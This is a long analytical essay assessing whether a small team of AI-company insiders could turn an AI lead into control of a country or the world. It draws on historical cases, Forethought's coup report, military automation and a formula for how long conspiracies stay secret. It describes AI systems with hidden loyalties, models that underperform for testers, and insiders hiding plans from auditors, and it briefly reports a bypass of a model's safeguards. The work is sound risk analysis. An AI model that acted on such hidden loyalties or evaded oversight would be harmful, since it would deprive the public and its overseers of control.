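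Other scholars give much of the credit to allies. Matthew Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. He also argues that the steel sword mattered more than guns and horses, but *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, in Times Higher Education, finds this part of his case less solid. In *Myths of military revolution*, J.C. Sharman argues that military innovations explain little of Europe's expansion before the Industrial Revolution. He credits local allies and, above all, the Europeans' deference to powerful states outside Europe. This explanation fits the Portuguese in Asia better than it fits Pizarro.

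Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without allies, but she thinks technology kept those allies loyal. The Tlaxcalans made peace after Cortés burned more than ten of their villages. When the Aztecs later captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards, many allies left, and by Cortés's account they came back after another ship brought powder and crossbows. Her explanation fits the sequence of events better than one that treats allies and weapons as competing causes. Seven ships arrived in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, which also undermines Kokotajlo's claim that Cortés was cut off from resupply.

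The conquests show that a group can win without being stronger than everyone else combined. They are weaker evidence that a slight technical advantage is enough, because the battlefield advantage in Mexico may have been very large.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not take over the world. It had far greater resources than any conquistador, which makes this the most important case on the other side. Part of the explanation is how few bombs it had. The figures below come from records that the US government later declassified. (Some older estimates are higher.)

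| Year | Bombs in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

The bombs were also difficult to deliver. Each weighed about five tons, and a team of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one. As late as 1948 the air force had only about thirty bombers fitted to carry them, all from one base in New Mexico, and those aircraft needed foreign airfields to reach most Soviet targets. The stockpile became large only as the monopoly was ending, with the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949.

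In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with atomic bombs. The committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, or do much to stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

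The Soviet army was itself a deterrent. The United States had cut its forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million two years later, while Soviet troops already occupied much of Eastern Europe. After any nuclear victory, troops would have had to occupy a country of some 170 million people that had just defeated Germany, and American voters wanted their soldiers home.

American leaders also had moral objections. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express permission. He told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. A few public figures later called for a preventive war, but no American government adopted the idea.

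The government tried to turn its monopoly into an international agreement instead. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not accept the loss of its veto. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it never took effect. Even with a monopoly on atomic weapons, the United States could not get the Soviet Union to accept inspectors.

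Half a century later, Mark Gubrud discussed a similar lead in molecular manufacturing. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that a country that outspent all others would have at most a few years to impose a world order. He thought it unlikely that any country would get that far ahead, or that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal. He also thought the leaders of a democracy would probably recoil from starting an unprovoked war even against a large power without nuclear weapons.

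The US nuclear monopoly is better evidence about whether a group could take over than about whether it would, because a democratic government's decision not to start a war is weak evidence of how twenty people who have already decided to seize power would act. But the shortage of bombs and bombers, and the need for an occupying army, would have hindered any owner, however ruthless. On the checklist for estimating a lead, the United States had a calendar lead of four years, but its arsenal took about that long to become formidable.

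### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

Almost everyone has heard of Cortés, but far fewer can name a conquistador who failed. Suppose a hundred expeditions set out and five succeed. If later histories describe all five successes but only five of the 95 failures, a reader will find ten expeditions and conclude that half succeeded, when the true rate was 5 per cent. This selection bias can mislead even an honest assessor who has checked every fact about every recorded case.

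Kokotajlo anticipated the charge of cherry-picking. He thought it could not be a coincidence that three such conquerors came from one small region in one generation. He had also predicted a third case before looking for one, and then found Albuquerque. That is some evidence that Spain and Portugal had a real advantage. But he was looking for another success, and such a search cannot show how often the advantage fails. The three cases are also not independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés.

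Kokotajlo wrote in the post that the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts. When a listener asked about failures after his talk, he guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or similar causes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, led one of the failed expeditions. He landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, and only four of those who went inland ever reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, a veteran of Peru, took about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539. He died on the way, about half of his men survived, and the expedition conquered nothing. Kokotajlo could best reply that neither man found an empire to capture. That is a reason to exclude them from an estimate of how often small forces defeat empires, but not from an estimate of how often such ventures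 succeed.

Large forces failed too. The Asian Review of Books review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* notes that Portugal and the Habsburgs sent many men and spent heavily in North Africa but gained little. It adds that the Omanis captured Mombasa from the Portuguese in 1698 despite its European-style fortifications, so even a port that had fallen to a small force might later be lost.

Robert Clive is one of the successes, and he is closer to the running case than any conquistador because he worked for a company. In 1757 he led about 3,000 men of the British East India Company, most of them Indian, against the ruler of Bengal, whose army was many times larger. The ruler's commander, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops. Eight years later the company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

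An assessor can put these cases in a small table and add to it.

| Case | Small force? | Did the opponent have firearms? | Took over a large state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pizarro in Peru | Yes | No | Yes |
| Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean | Yes | Yes | No, ports only |
| Clive in Bengal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Narváez in Florida | Yes | No | No |
| De Soto in North America | Yes | No | No |
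| Portugal and the Habsburgs in North Africa | No | Yes | No |
| The United States, 1945 to 1949 | No | Yes | No, and did not try |

The success rate, or base rate, depends on which of these cases the assessor treats as comparable to the scenario (the reference class).

| Reference class | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's three, judged by what each set out to do | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Small forces that took over a large state | 3 of 6 | 50% |
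| Small forces in the Americas that did so | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Everyone in the table who did so | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Those whose opponents had firearms | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Everyone in the table who took over the world | 0 of 8 | 0% |

These percentages come from eight hand-picked cases, so none of them is an estimate for AI. They are useful because they show how much the base rate varies with the class of cases chosen. Anyone who offers a single historical base rate should say which class it comes from and why they chose it. The class with armed opponents seems closest to a modern takeover.

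The zero in the last row needs care as well. A common correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of success next time as:

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For no successes in eight cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1 in 10. If the assessor adds forty failed would-be world conquerors, it gives 1 in 50, a fivefold change that comes only from looking up more cases. For an event that has never happened, history can show which steps are hard, but it is of little use for estimating the probability of completing all of them.

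### What carries over to a team that rules no state

A modern team could also exploit divisions among its opponents, since governments distrust one another and so do factions within them. It could offer its technology to one side, as Cortés offered his soldiers to the Tlaxcalans. The team would not need perfect unity either, since Cortés fought a Spanish army in the middle of his campaign and Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves.

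But an ally can also use the small group and then turn on it. Kokotajlo asked why no local ruler used the Spaniards to defeat rivals and then discarded them. Part of the answer may be the ships, which showed that more Spaniards would keep coming. Twenty insiders at an AI company would have no reinforcements. If they allied with a government, its police could enter their building, and the government might take the AI and imprison them.

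Surprise could help a small team today, but less than it helped the Spanish conquistadors. Atahualpa let Pizarro come close because he did not expect a kidnapping, and modern leaders misjudge people too. But the Spaniards also had an advantage in information that nobody could have today. Moctezuma kept watch on the coast from 1517 and had painters record the newcomers' numbers, ships and horses, but almost none of the wise men he consulted from across his lands could tell him anything useful about the strangers. Meanwhile, Aztec treasures were on show in Brussels, where the artist Albrecht Dürer admired them in July 1520, a year before the conquest was complete. Today's governments know who runs the leading AI companies and where their data centres are. If one government fell to a new method, the others could hear of it within minutes, whereas Atahualpa apparently had no warning from what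 had happened to Moctezuma twelve years before.

The world also has no single ruler for a small team to capture. A University of Warwick lecture on the conquests lists centralized native government among the standard explanations for Spanish success. In a centralized empire, whoever holds the ruler can at least try to command everyone else. A group that captured a modern president, or seized one country in a coup, would still have to overcome every other state, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Those weapons could deter an open attack, but they offer less protection against a team that gains influence through persuasion or political deals. Kokotajlo himself expects that an AI takeover would mostly not be military.

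Based on the historical check, the twenty insiders in the running case would not have to outproduce the world before they began. But they would need many others to obey them, and they would have to stop the most powerful of those others from taking the AI.

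## Judging whether a lead in AI would give a few people control

Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies, and rulers still depend on other people. Soldiers, officials and workers patrol the streets, collect the taxes and run the power stations, and they can refuse. This is the strongest ordinary reason to doubt that twenty people could take over even one country, because however good their plan, they would need people outside the group to carry out their orders.

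Most refusals are quiet, as when officials delay orders, leak or withhold cooperation. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes this resistance as a long-standing protection for democracy and warns that AI surveillance could expose the officials involved. Soldiers can protect democracy too. According to Forethought, mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Rulers who fear disobedience often promote loyal people over able ones, which makes their governments work badly.

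AI could spare a ruler that choice by doing the work of the people who might refuse. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, explains how this would work in an army. A general's order to take an island becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the ranks. Officers nearly always obey, but they can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Machines that always obey would remove these checks. The US Air Force is already developing drones that fly in a small group directed by one crewed aircraft, replacing human wingmen who could hesitate.

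Torges argues that the danger of a coup rises long before an army is fully automated, because it depends on how few people control a decisive share of the force. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to agree, and each independently has an even chance of agreeing. All ten would agree about once in a thousand times. If the coup needed only three commanders, all three would agree one time in eight. Real commanders watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a large group may all join once success looks certain. But a smaller group still has fewer people who might start a refusal.

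### The three risk factors in Forethought's report

The coup report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is the fullest account of how AI could replace the cooperation that a coup now requires. It assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts, robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers, and very large numbers of AI systems. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies, each doing a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. AI was far from this level when the report came out in April 2025, as the report acknowledged.

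Forethought's first risk factor is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. A leader can want this without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a company's engineers ask for extra ethical limits on an AI system that will replace senior staff, and managers reject the limits because they would reduce productivity. In another, a head of state who is also commander-in-chief presses for military robots to follow presidential orders. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. This is hard to settle because the authorities may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and a war would leave less time to think about it. Of the three risk factors, this is the easiest to imagine, since every step can happen in public and for ordinary reasons.

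The second is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its apparent users. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, though in 2025 Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. It expects the risk to grow when AI does most AI research. A chief executive could then have obedient AI systems build a secret loyalty into the next generation, with no human developers to notice, and each generation could pass it on. The loyalty might be several generations old by the time an army tested a system for hidden aims.

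Detection methods will improve too, and Forethought does not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than finding one. It worries that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or will not get full access to its models and training data. The evidence on this point is thin. A model that hides an aim in a laboratory demonstration might not keep it through years of retraining, some of it by people outside the plot.

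The third is exclusive access. Forethought expects fewer projects at the frontier as training costs rise, AI speeds up the leader's research, and governments perhaps merge projects for security. This has not happened so far. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI led the field in 2025 and are still close together. Access could also narrow inside a company. Managers may restrict a dangerous capability to a few employees but exempt themselves, and once AI can do the research, human researchers no longer need access for their work. In 2025 no rule required a company to disclose what its internal models could do.

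Each factor makes the others more likely. Openly obedient AI inside a company could help hide loyalties in later systems. Leaders with exclusive access would get better advice on getting obedient systems adopted and better tools for hiding a loyalty from auditors. A secretly loyal system could also create exclusive access by doing its best work only for its hidden master and performing worse for everyone else, including testers. Giving each factor a small probability and multiplying them as if they were unrelated therefore produces too low a result. Conversely, all three factors weaken if several companies have equally good AI and check one another's systems.

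### The main paths to a coup

Forethought describes four paths that use military AI, and a group of conventional ones.

| Path | What must already exist | Who is best placed to try |
|---|---|---|
| Command rules that put one person's orders first | Autonomous weapons in wide use | Heads of state, senior officers |
| Secret loyalty in military systems | Autonomous weapons in wide use, from a supplier whose AI others cannot properly check | Leaders of an AI company |
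| Hacking of military systems | Autonomous weapons in wide use, and cyber abilities far beyond the defenders' | Anyone with exclusive access |
| A secret private force | AI and robots that design and manufacture almost without people | Heads of state, officers, leaders of an AI company |
| A conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks on a leader | Ordinary political or military office, plus better AI than opponents have | Heads of state, officers |

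The conventional paths to power have by far the most historical precedent, as more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. AI could help a leader win elections, watch opponents and enforce the law selectively against them. It could also help plotters persuade an army that their success is inevitable, especially if most officers take advice from the same AI system. Officers could come to rely on AI in this way well before armies have robot soldiers. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, War on the Rocks, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

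The first three paths need armed forces that have already automated on a large scale. Forethought replies that part of the army might be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. This is true, but it helps a general much more than a technology executive. A general with a few battalions can make the rest of the army expect the coup to succeed, and in Singh's account that expectation decides the outcome. An executive with a robot force of the same size looks more like a foreign invader, and soldiers may well decide to fight.

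The twenty insiders in the running case hold no public office, so they can't use the methods in the first and last rows of the table unless they recruit someone who holds one. Otherwise, they have to rely on secret loyalty, hacking or a private force.

### Armies that change slowly

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) shows how far today's armed forces are from what those paths require. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its people guard and operate its aircraft, ships, tanks and guns, most of which have no connection to the internet. As one company commander among hundreds, Steckler was responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it. Most drones that armies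 now call AI-enabled still have human pilots, and crews have to switch them on or launch them.

Steckler also expects replacement to take a long time. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

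Steckler is arguing against a takeover by rogue AI, and only part of his case applies to people who use AI. The facts about guarded and crewed equipment apply to both. But two of the obstacles he lists are that the AI would have to want power and that humans would have to be careless enough to give it power. Human plotters already want power. They can also use normal channels, since a president can order an army to adopt an AI system and a company can sell the army one.

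Torges gives the main reply to the argument about slow adoption, which is that a country can be forced to automate its military once a rival does. Forethought adds that millions of AI researchers would advance military technology faster than ever before, making it riskier to wait. The cavalry example is a reason to be less confident in this reply, because even a world war did not modernize every unit at once. But an army can adopt important new weapons while some of its units still use old ones. It is most useful to track how soon autonomous systems make up a decisive share of the force and how many people can give them orders. Total military spending on AI is a poor measure of either.

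Steckler's objection is therefore very strong against a takeover in the next few years, but it weakens as armies replace crews with machines. He concedes that any single obstacle could be overcome, but argues that overcoming all of them is unlikely.

A private force would avoid the problem of crewed and guarded equipment, but Forethought accepts that building an army today is slow and visible and needs many people. In its illustration, a company automates its own work, raises trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and general-purpose robots for civilian use. It turns to weapons only when the government tries to break it up. The government in this story can see the factories, though not the plan, and would have to let one company build up enormous industrial power. For most of that time, the company would also need chips, land, electricity and machinery from others.

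### The people who run the machines

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, raised a different objection in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. They agree that AI gives autocrats new ways to monitor unreliable subordinates or replace them. But AI systems need engineers and data scientists to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler cannot judge whether these people are doing their work honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier compare them to the Praetorian Guard, the soldiers who protected Rome's emperors and eventually auctioned off the empire. Engineers who run a surveillance system can decide which threats the ruler hears about, and during a revolt they could delay the warnings by a few hours.

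Governments already treat such people as hard to replace. When computer specialists began to leave Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from conscription and subsidized mortgages. Most autocracies also cannot build the best AI and would have to rent it from foreign companies, whose staff answer partly to another government.

A state's ordinary staff can resist too. China tested a system called Zero Trust that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that even with surveillance, autocrats still depend on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

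Forethought assumes that AI will do AI research better than people. Such AI could presumably also maintain and retrain itself, which would let a ruler dismiss the engineers along with everyone else. Gunitsky and Schneier think AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, so the disagreement is largely about when, or whether, AI will reach the level Forethought assumes.

Their argument is also less reassuring about a company than about a dictator, because they predict that power will move towards whoever runs the machines, and the twenty insiders may be those people. The insiders would not have to trust separate engineers, though they would still have to trust one another. But obstructing a ruler is much easier than replacing one. An engineer needs only access to the system to delay a warning, while a group that wants to govern needs people or machines to carry out its orders across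 a whole country.

### From one country to the world

If the insiders seized their own government, they would still face every other government, including those of eight other nuclear powers. A country can deter an enemy with a larger economy and better technology if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to do unacceptable damage in return. Some nuclear powers keep missiles on submarines because submarines are hard for an attacker to find.

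AI might weaken this protection. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials, raises the possibility that future AI will make the oceans transparent, exposing the submarines. That would be a serious change, but an attacker would still need near-perfect results on the first attempt. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. That leaves about a 40 per cent chance that at least one survives to retaliate. Other countries could also respond as the threat grew. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A frightened defender could use such threats, just as an aggressor could.

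The need for human cooperation also lasts longer in nuclear forces than in the rest of the armed forces. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority at the Pentagon, according to Scharre and Depp in War on the Rocks. As long as people control the launch, a group that had seized a government would need officers willing to carry out its nuclear orders.

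Deterrence works less well against a group that has not yet taken a country. Gunitsky observes in *We're all going to die?* that terrorist groups are much harder to deter than states. Similarly, China could hardly threaten twenty people in a Californian office without also threatening the United States. Once the group governed a country, other states could threaten its cities, although rulers who cared little about their population might take risks that an elected government would not.

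A better reply to the nuclear objection is that the new rulers might not need to attack anyone, because their country could outgrow the others or make them dependent on its AI. But a coup may be over in days, while outgrowing the world would take years even at the fast growth rates Forethought considers. Foreign governments would know about the coup from the first day, so the group would lose surprise, the advantage a small team depends on most. Those governments could stop selling the country chips and machinery, pool their AI research and prepare their forces.

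Dependence would still give the group some influence. A government that runs its ministries on another country's AI cannot easily defy whoever controls access. But China has its own AI companies, and a state that loses access can switch to another supplier with some difficulty, so the group's influence over its customers would fall far short of lasting control over every government.

### What happened when a government ordered a company to stop

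The US government's actions in June 2026 were the clearest test so far of whether a state can restrain a leading AI company. MacRumors' *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Available Again After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It offered a second new model, Mythos 5, to companies and agencies that defend critical infrastructure. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards that let the model look for weaknesses in software, and Amazon's chief executive told officials.

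On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). On June 26 the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and about 100 organizations reportedly regained access (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to new safeguards and to give the government access to future models before release (MeriTalk, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*).

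The two sides disputed the reasons. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the flaw could help to make a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed a few minor weaknesses that other companies' models could also find. Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority plausible, but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog raised similar doubts. Anthropic still obeyed at once. This is good evidence that a government can quickly switch off a commercial product when the company's staff, offices and customers are within its reach, even if the legal basis is contestable.

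The episode is much weaker evidence about the running case. The government knew about the models because Anthropic had released them and another company had tested one, whereas the insiders would keep theirs secret. By Anthropic's account, the order also did not stop American employees from using the models, which never left the company's servers, so twenty American conspirators could have gone on working. Restricting foreign employees might even help such a group, because fewer colleagues would be able to see what the system was doing.

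Anthropic also had good reason to comply, since it wanted to keep selling its products. People about to seize power would care less about losing customers. The government had its own reasons to settle quickly, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry, as Rozenshtein notes. The government would have been in a weaker position if its army had depended on the models. An assessor should therefore consider that a government's power over an AI company can shrink as the government comes to rely on that company.

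The same events are less reassuring if the group includes a head of government. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. A company can therefore refuse a government's demands, but the government can punish it. In June, officials also decided which organizations could use Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that another developer limited the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the government had still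 not published its rules in October. Officials who can choose who gets the best AI can keep it from dangerous users, but they can also reserve it for themselves and their allies.

### Three questions for any proposed path

Anyone who proposes a route from a lead in AI to control should be able to say whose cooperation it needs, who could stop it and how long it takes. The answers differ at each stage, so an assessor should ask all three questions about the company, then the country, then the rest of the world. The table gives answers for the running case, assuming that the insiders choose secret loyalty in military systems. The durations are illustrative.

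| Stage | Whose cooperation is needed? | Who could stop it? | How long does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the company | Staff who train, secure and test the AI, unless AI has replaced them | One employee who reports it, the board, outside auditors | Months |
| Their own country | Officials who buy the systems, officers who deploy them, soldiers who do not fight back | The government, human-crewed forces, rival companies that inspect the systems | Several years |
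| The rest of the world | Foreign suppliers and governments | Any nuclear power, or a coalition that cuts off trade | Several more years |

Some people have to know about a takeover plan and agree to it. Many more can help without knowing, like a procurement officer who buys a system that has passed its tests. Others only have to stand aside, but a plan that needs a million soldiers to do nothing still depends on them. If AI is supposed to replace these people, the assessor should ask who would install it and whether that person could refuse. An answer such as "the AI will find a way" doesn't identify anyone, so the assessor has nothing to check.

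Someone who could in principle stop a plan can do so only if they learn of it in time, have the authority to act and still have the means. A board that can dismiss the chief executive won't stop a plan it doesn't know about. A government may have the authority to close a data centre but hesitate if its own defences depend on the data centre.

The last column shows the biggest problem for the twenty insiders. Their calendar lead is four months, but armed forces would probably need years to deploy enough autonomous weapons. A secret loyalty might remain in place after rivals caught up, but those rivals would then have AI good enough to look for it, and the government could hire them to inspect what it had bought. For this path to work, the insiders would have to keep a much longer lead, or the army would have to automate much faster than Steckler expects, or the loyalty would have to go undetected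 by equally capable AI.

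## Judging whether the preparations could stay secret

On the secret-loyalty path, the twenty insiders would be weaker than their opponents for several years, so they win only if none of those opponents acts in time. An opponent has to notice the preparations, decide what they mean and act effectively. If the government needs six months to do that, and the insiders need three years before it can no longer stop them, they have to stay hidden for the first two and a half years.

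A group may need to hide that its technology exists, how well it works, or what the group plans to do with it. The technology's existence is hard to hide if the work needs factories or large purchases. Its capability is easier to hide, because someone can watch a building for years without learning how well the machines inside work. Intentions may leave no physical trace, but any member can reveal them in a single conversation. The insiders in the running case could not, and would not need to, hide that their company builds AI.

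### The Manhattan Project and Aum Shinrikyo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and few of them knew what they were making. As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee on wartime spending that came across one of the project's plants. He agreed to stop asking about it and learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

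Soviet intelligence did much better. Its agents reported on British plans for a bomb in 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, later passed on details of the bomb's design. Neither knew the other was spying, so Soviet intelligence could check their reports against each other. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this silence probably meant a secret programme.

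People who knew about the Manhattan Project could still misjudge its capability. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer, called it "the biggest fool thing we have ever done" and was sure the bomb would not explode. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well. Someone with a clear view of an AI project could likewise underestimate what it will be able to do.

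Soviet knowledge of the Manhattan Project did not stop it either. The Soviet Union was an American ally fighting for its survival, and it used what it learned to build its own bomb. Discovering a secret project protects the rest of the world only if whoever discovers it is willing and able to intervene.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group led by Shoko Asahara, is closer in size to a small team. It had roughly ten thousand followers in Japan, but a small inner circle directed its weapons effort from about 1990 to 1995. According to Nielsen, it wanted weapons that could kill nearly all humans. In 1994 it organized itself into "ministries", like a government preparing to take power.

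The group was not well hidden. In 1989 members murdered a lawyer working against it, his wife and their baby son, and people suspected the group at once. But the police were cautious because it was a recognized religion, and they did not solve the case for almost six years. When the group killed eight people with poison gas in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims, and connected the evidence only over the following months. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, the group attacked the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The police raided its buildings two days later.

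Aum Shinrikyo kept its intentions secret for about five years, mainly because nobody connected the warning signs, and it still came nowhere near its aims. Secrecy probably contributed to that failure, since a group that hides its purpose cannot openly recruit experts or ask outsiders to check its work. AI could remove part of this handicap by supplying the expertise. The subway attack also shows that detection can be dangerous, because plotters who learn that the police are close may act early with whatever they have.

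### A formula for how long conspiracies last

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to put numbers on secrecy. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that claims such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to keep quiet for too long. His formula for the chance that a conspiracy has failed after t years is:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

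N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody exposes it that year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats φ as a constant rate of failure, as physicists do with radioactive decay.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that whistleblowers had exposed. One was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The others were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation's use of unsound forensic tests. He assumed that each scandal had at least an even chance of coming to light by the time it did. The final column below applies his rates to twenty insiders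 over five years.

| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per person per year (p) | Risk for the twenty insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 0.04% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 0.04% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 2.4% |

For the PRISM rate the working is:

φ = 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)²⁰ ≈ 0.0000818

L = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.0000818) ≈ 0.0004

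Grimes's formula suggests that twenty people could easily keep the plan secret, with about one chance in 2,400 that it comes out within five years. Enormous conspiracies are much harder to hide. Grimes calculated that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA would almost certainly fail within four years.

Readers soon found a mistake. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that the paper used a formula for a constant failure rate even where the number of conspirators fell over time. The resulting curves showed the chance that a plot had already failed going down as years passed, as if dead patients could come back to life. Five weeks after publication, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of the yearly rates:

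L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The integral runs from the start of the conspiracy to the year in question. The results for the twenty insiders don't change, because N is constant in that case.

Martin Robbins, another reader in the same discussion, made an objection that matters more here. He argued that nobody can draw a general leak rate from three cases, especially when one rate is more than fifty times the others. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. Robbins was right about the evidence, since the choice of case alone moves the risk for the insiders from 0.04 to 2.4 per cent, and there is little reason to think either figure fits a plot to take over the world.

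### Why the formula gives too low a risk

Grimes chose numbers that favoured the conspirators, because he wanted to argue that large conspiracies would fail even then. For PRISM he counted every NSA employee as an insider, although he thought the true number was much smaller. Counting more people lowers p, because it spreads one leak over a larger group. If only 300 people had known, p would be a hundred times higher, and the risk for the insiders would be about 4 per cent. A cautious lower limit on p is useful for arguing against moon-landing conspiracy theories, but an assessor who uses it as a best estimate for a small plot will overestimate the plotters' chances of keeping it secret.

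He also left out discovery by outsiders, which may be the main danger for a small group under surveillance. Suppose, for illustration, that auditors, rival companies and intelligence services together have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the plan in any year. Their chance of missing it for five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the risk of discovery is about 67 per cent even if no insider talks. Adding Grimes's lowest leak rate raises that risk by less than 0.02 percentage points.

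Surveillance also changes the leak rate. An investigator can question the insiders separately, search their messages or offer one of them a lighter sentence, and one confession can lead to another. The formula, however, treats each person's chance of leaking as small, fixed and independent of everyone else's. If each insider had a 1 per cent chance each year of exposing the plan, the five-year risk from leaks alone would be 60 per cent.

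There are also reasons to think exposure is less likely. As Grimes acknowledges, using only exposed conspiracies may make leaks look more common than they are. People who share a strong motive may also keep quiet for longer than civil servants with doubts. And a leak does not always lead to action, for example if an employee reports the twenty insiders to a manager who is part of the plot. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the forensic failures, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors over several years before the scandal became public.

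### What AI makes easier and harder to hide

AI could reduce the number of people who might notice preparations for a takeover. Whistleblowers are usually people an organization needs for its ordinary work, such as the contractor Edward Snowden. If AI systems do most of a company's research and security work, insiders planning a takeover have fewer colleagues to deceive. They can also keep their best model inside the company, where customers and independent testers never see it. Their instructions to the AI will leave records, but those records protect others only if someone outside the plot can read them.

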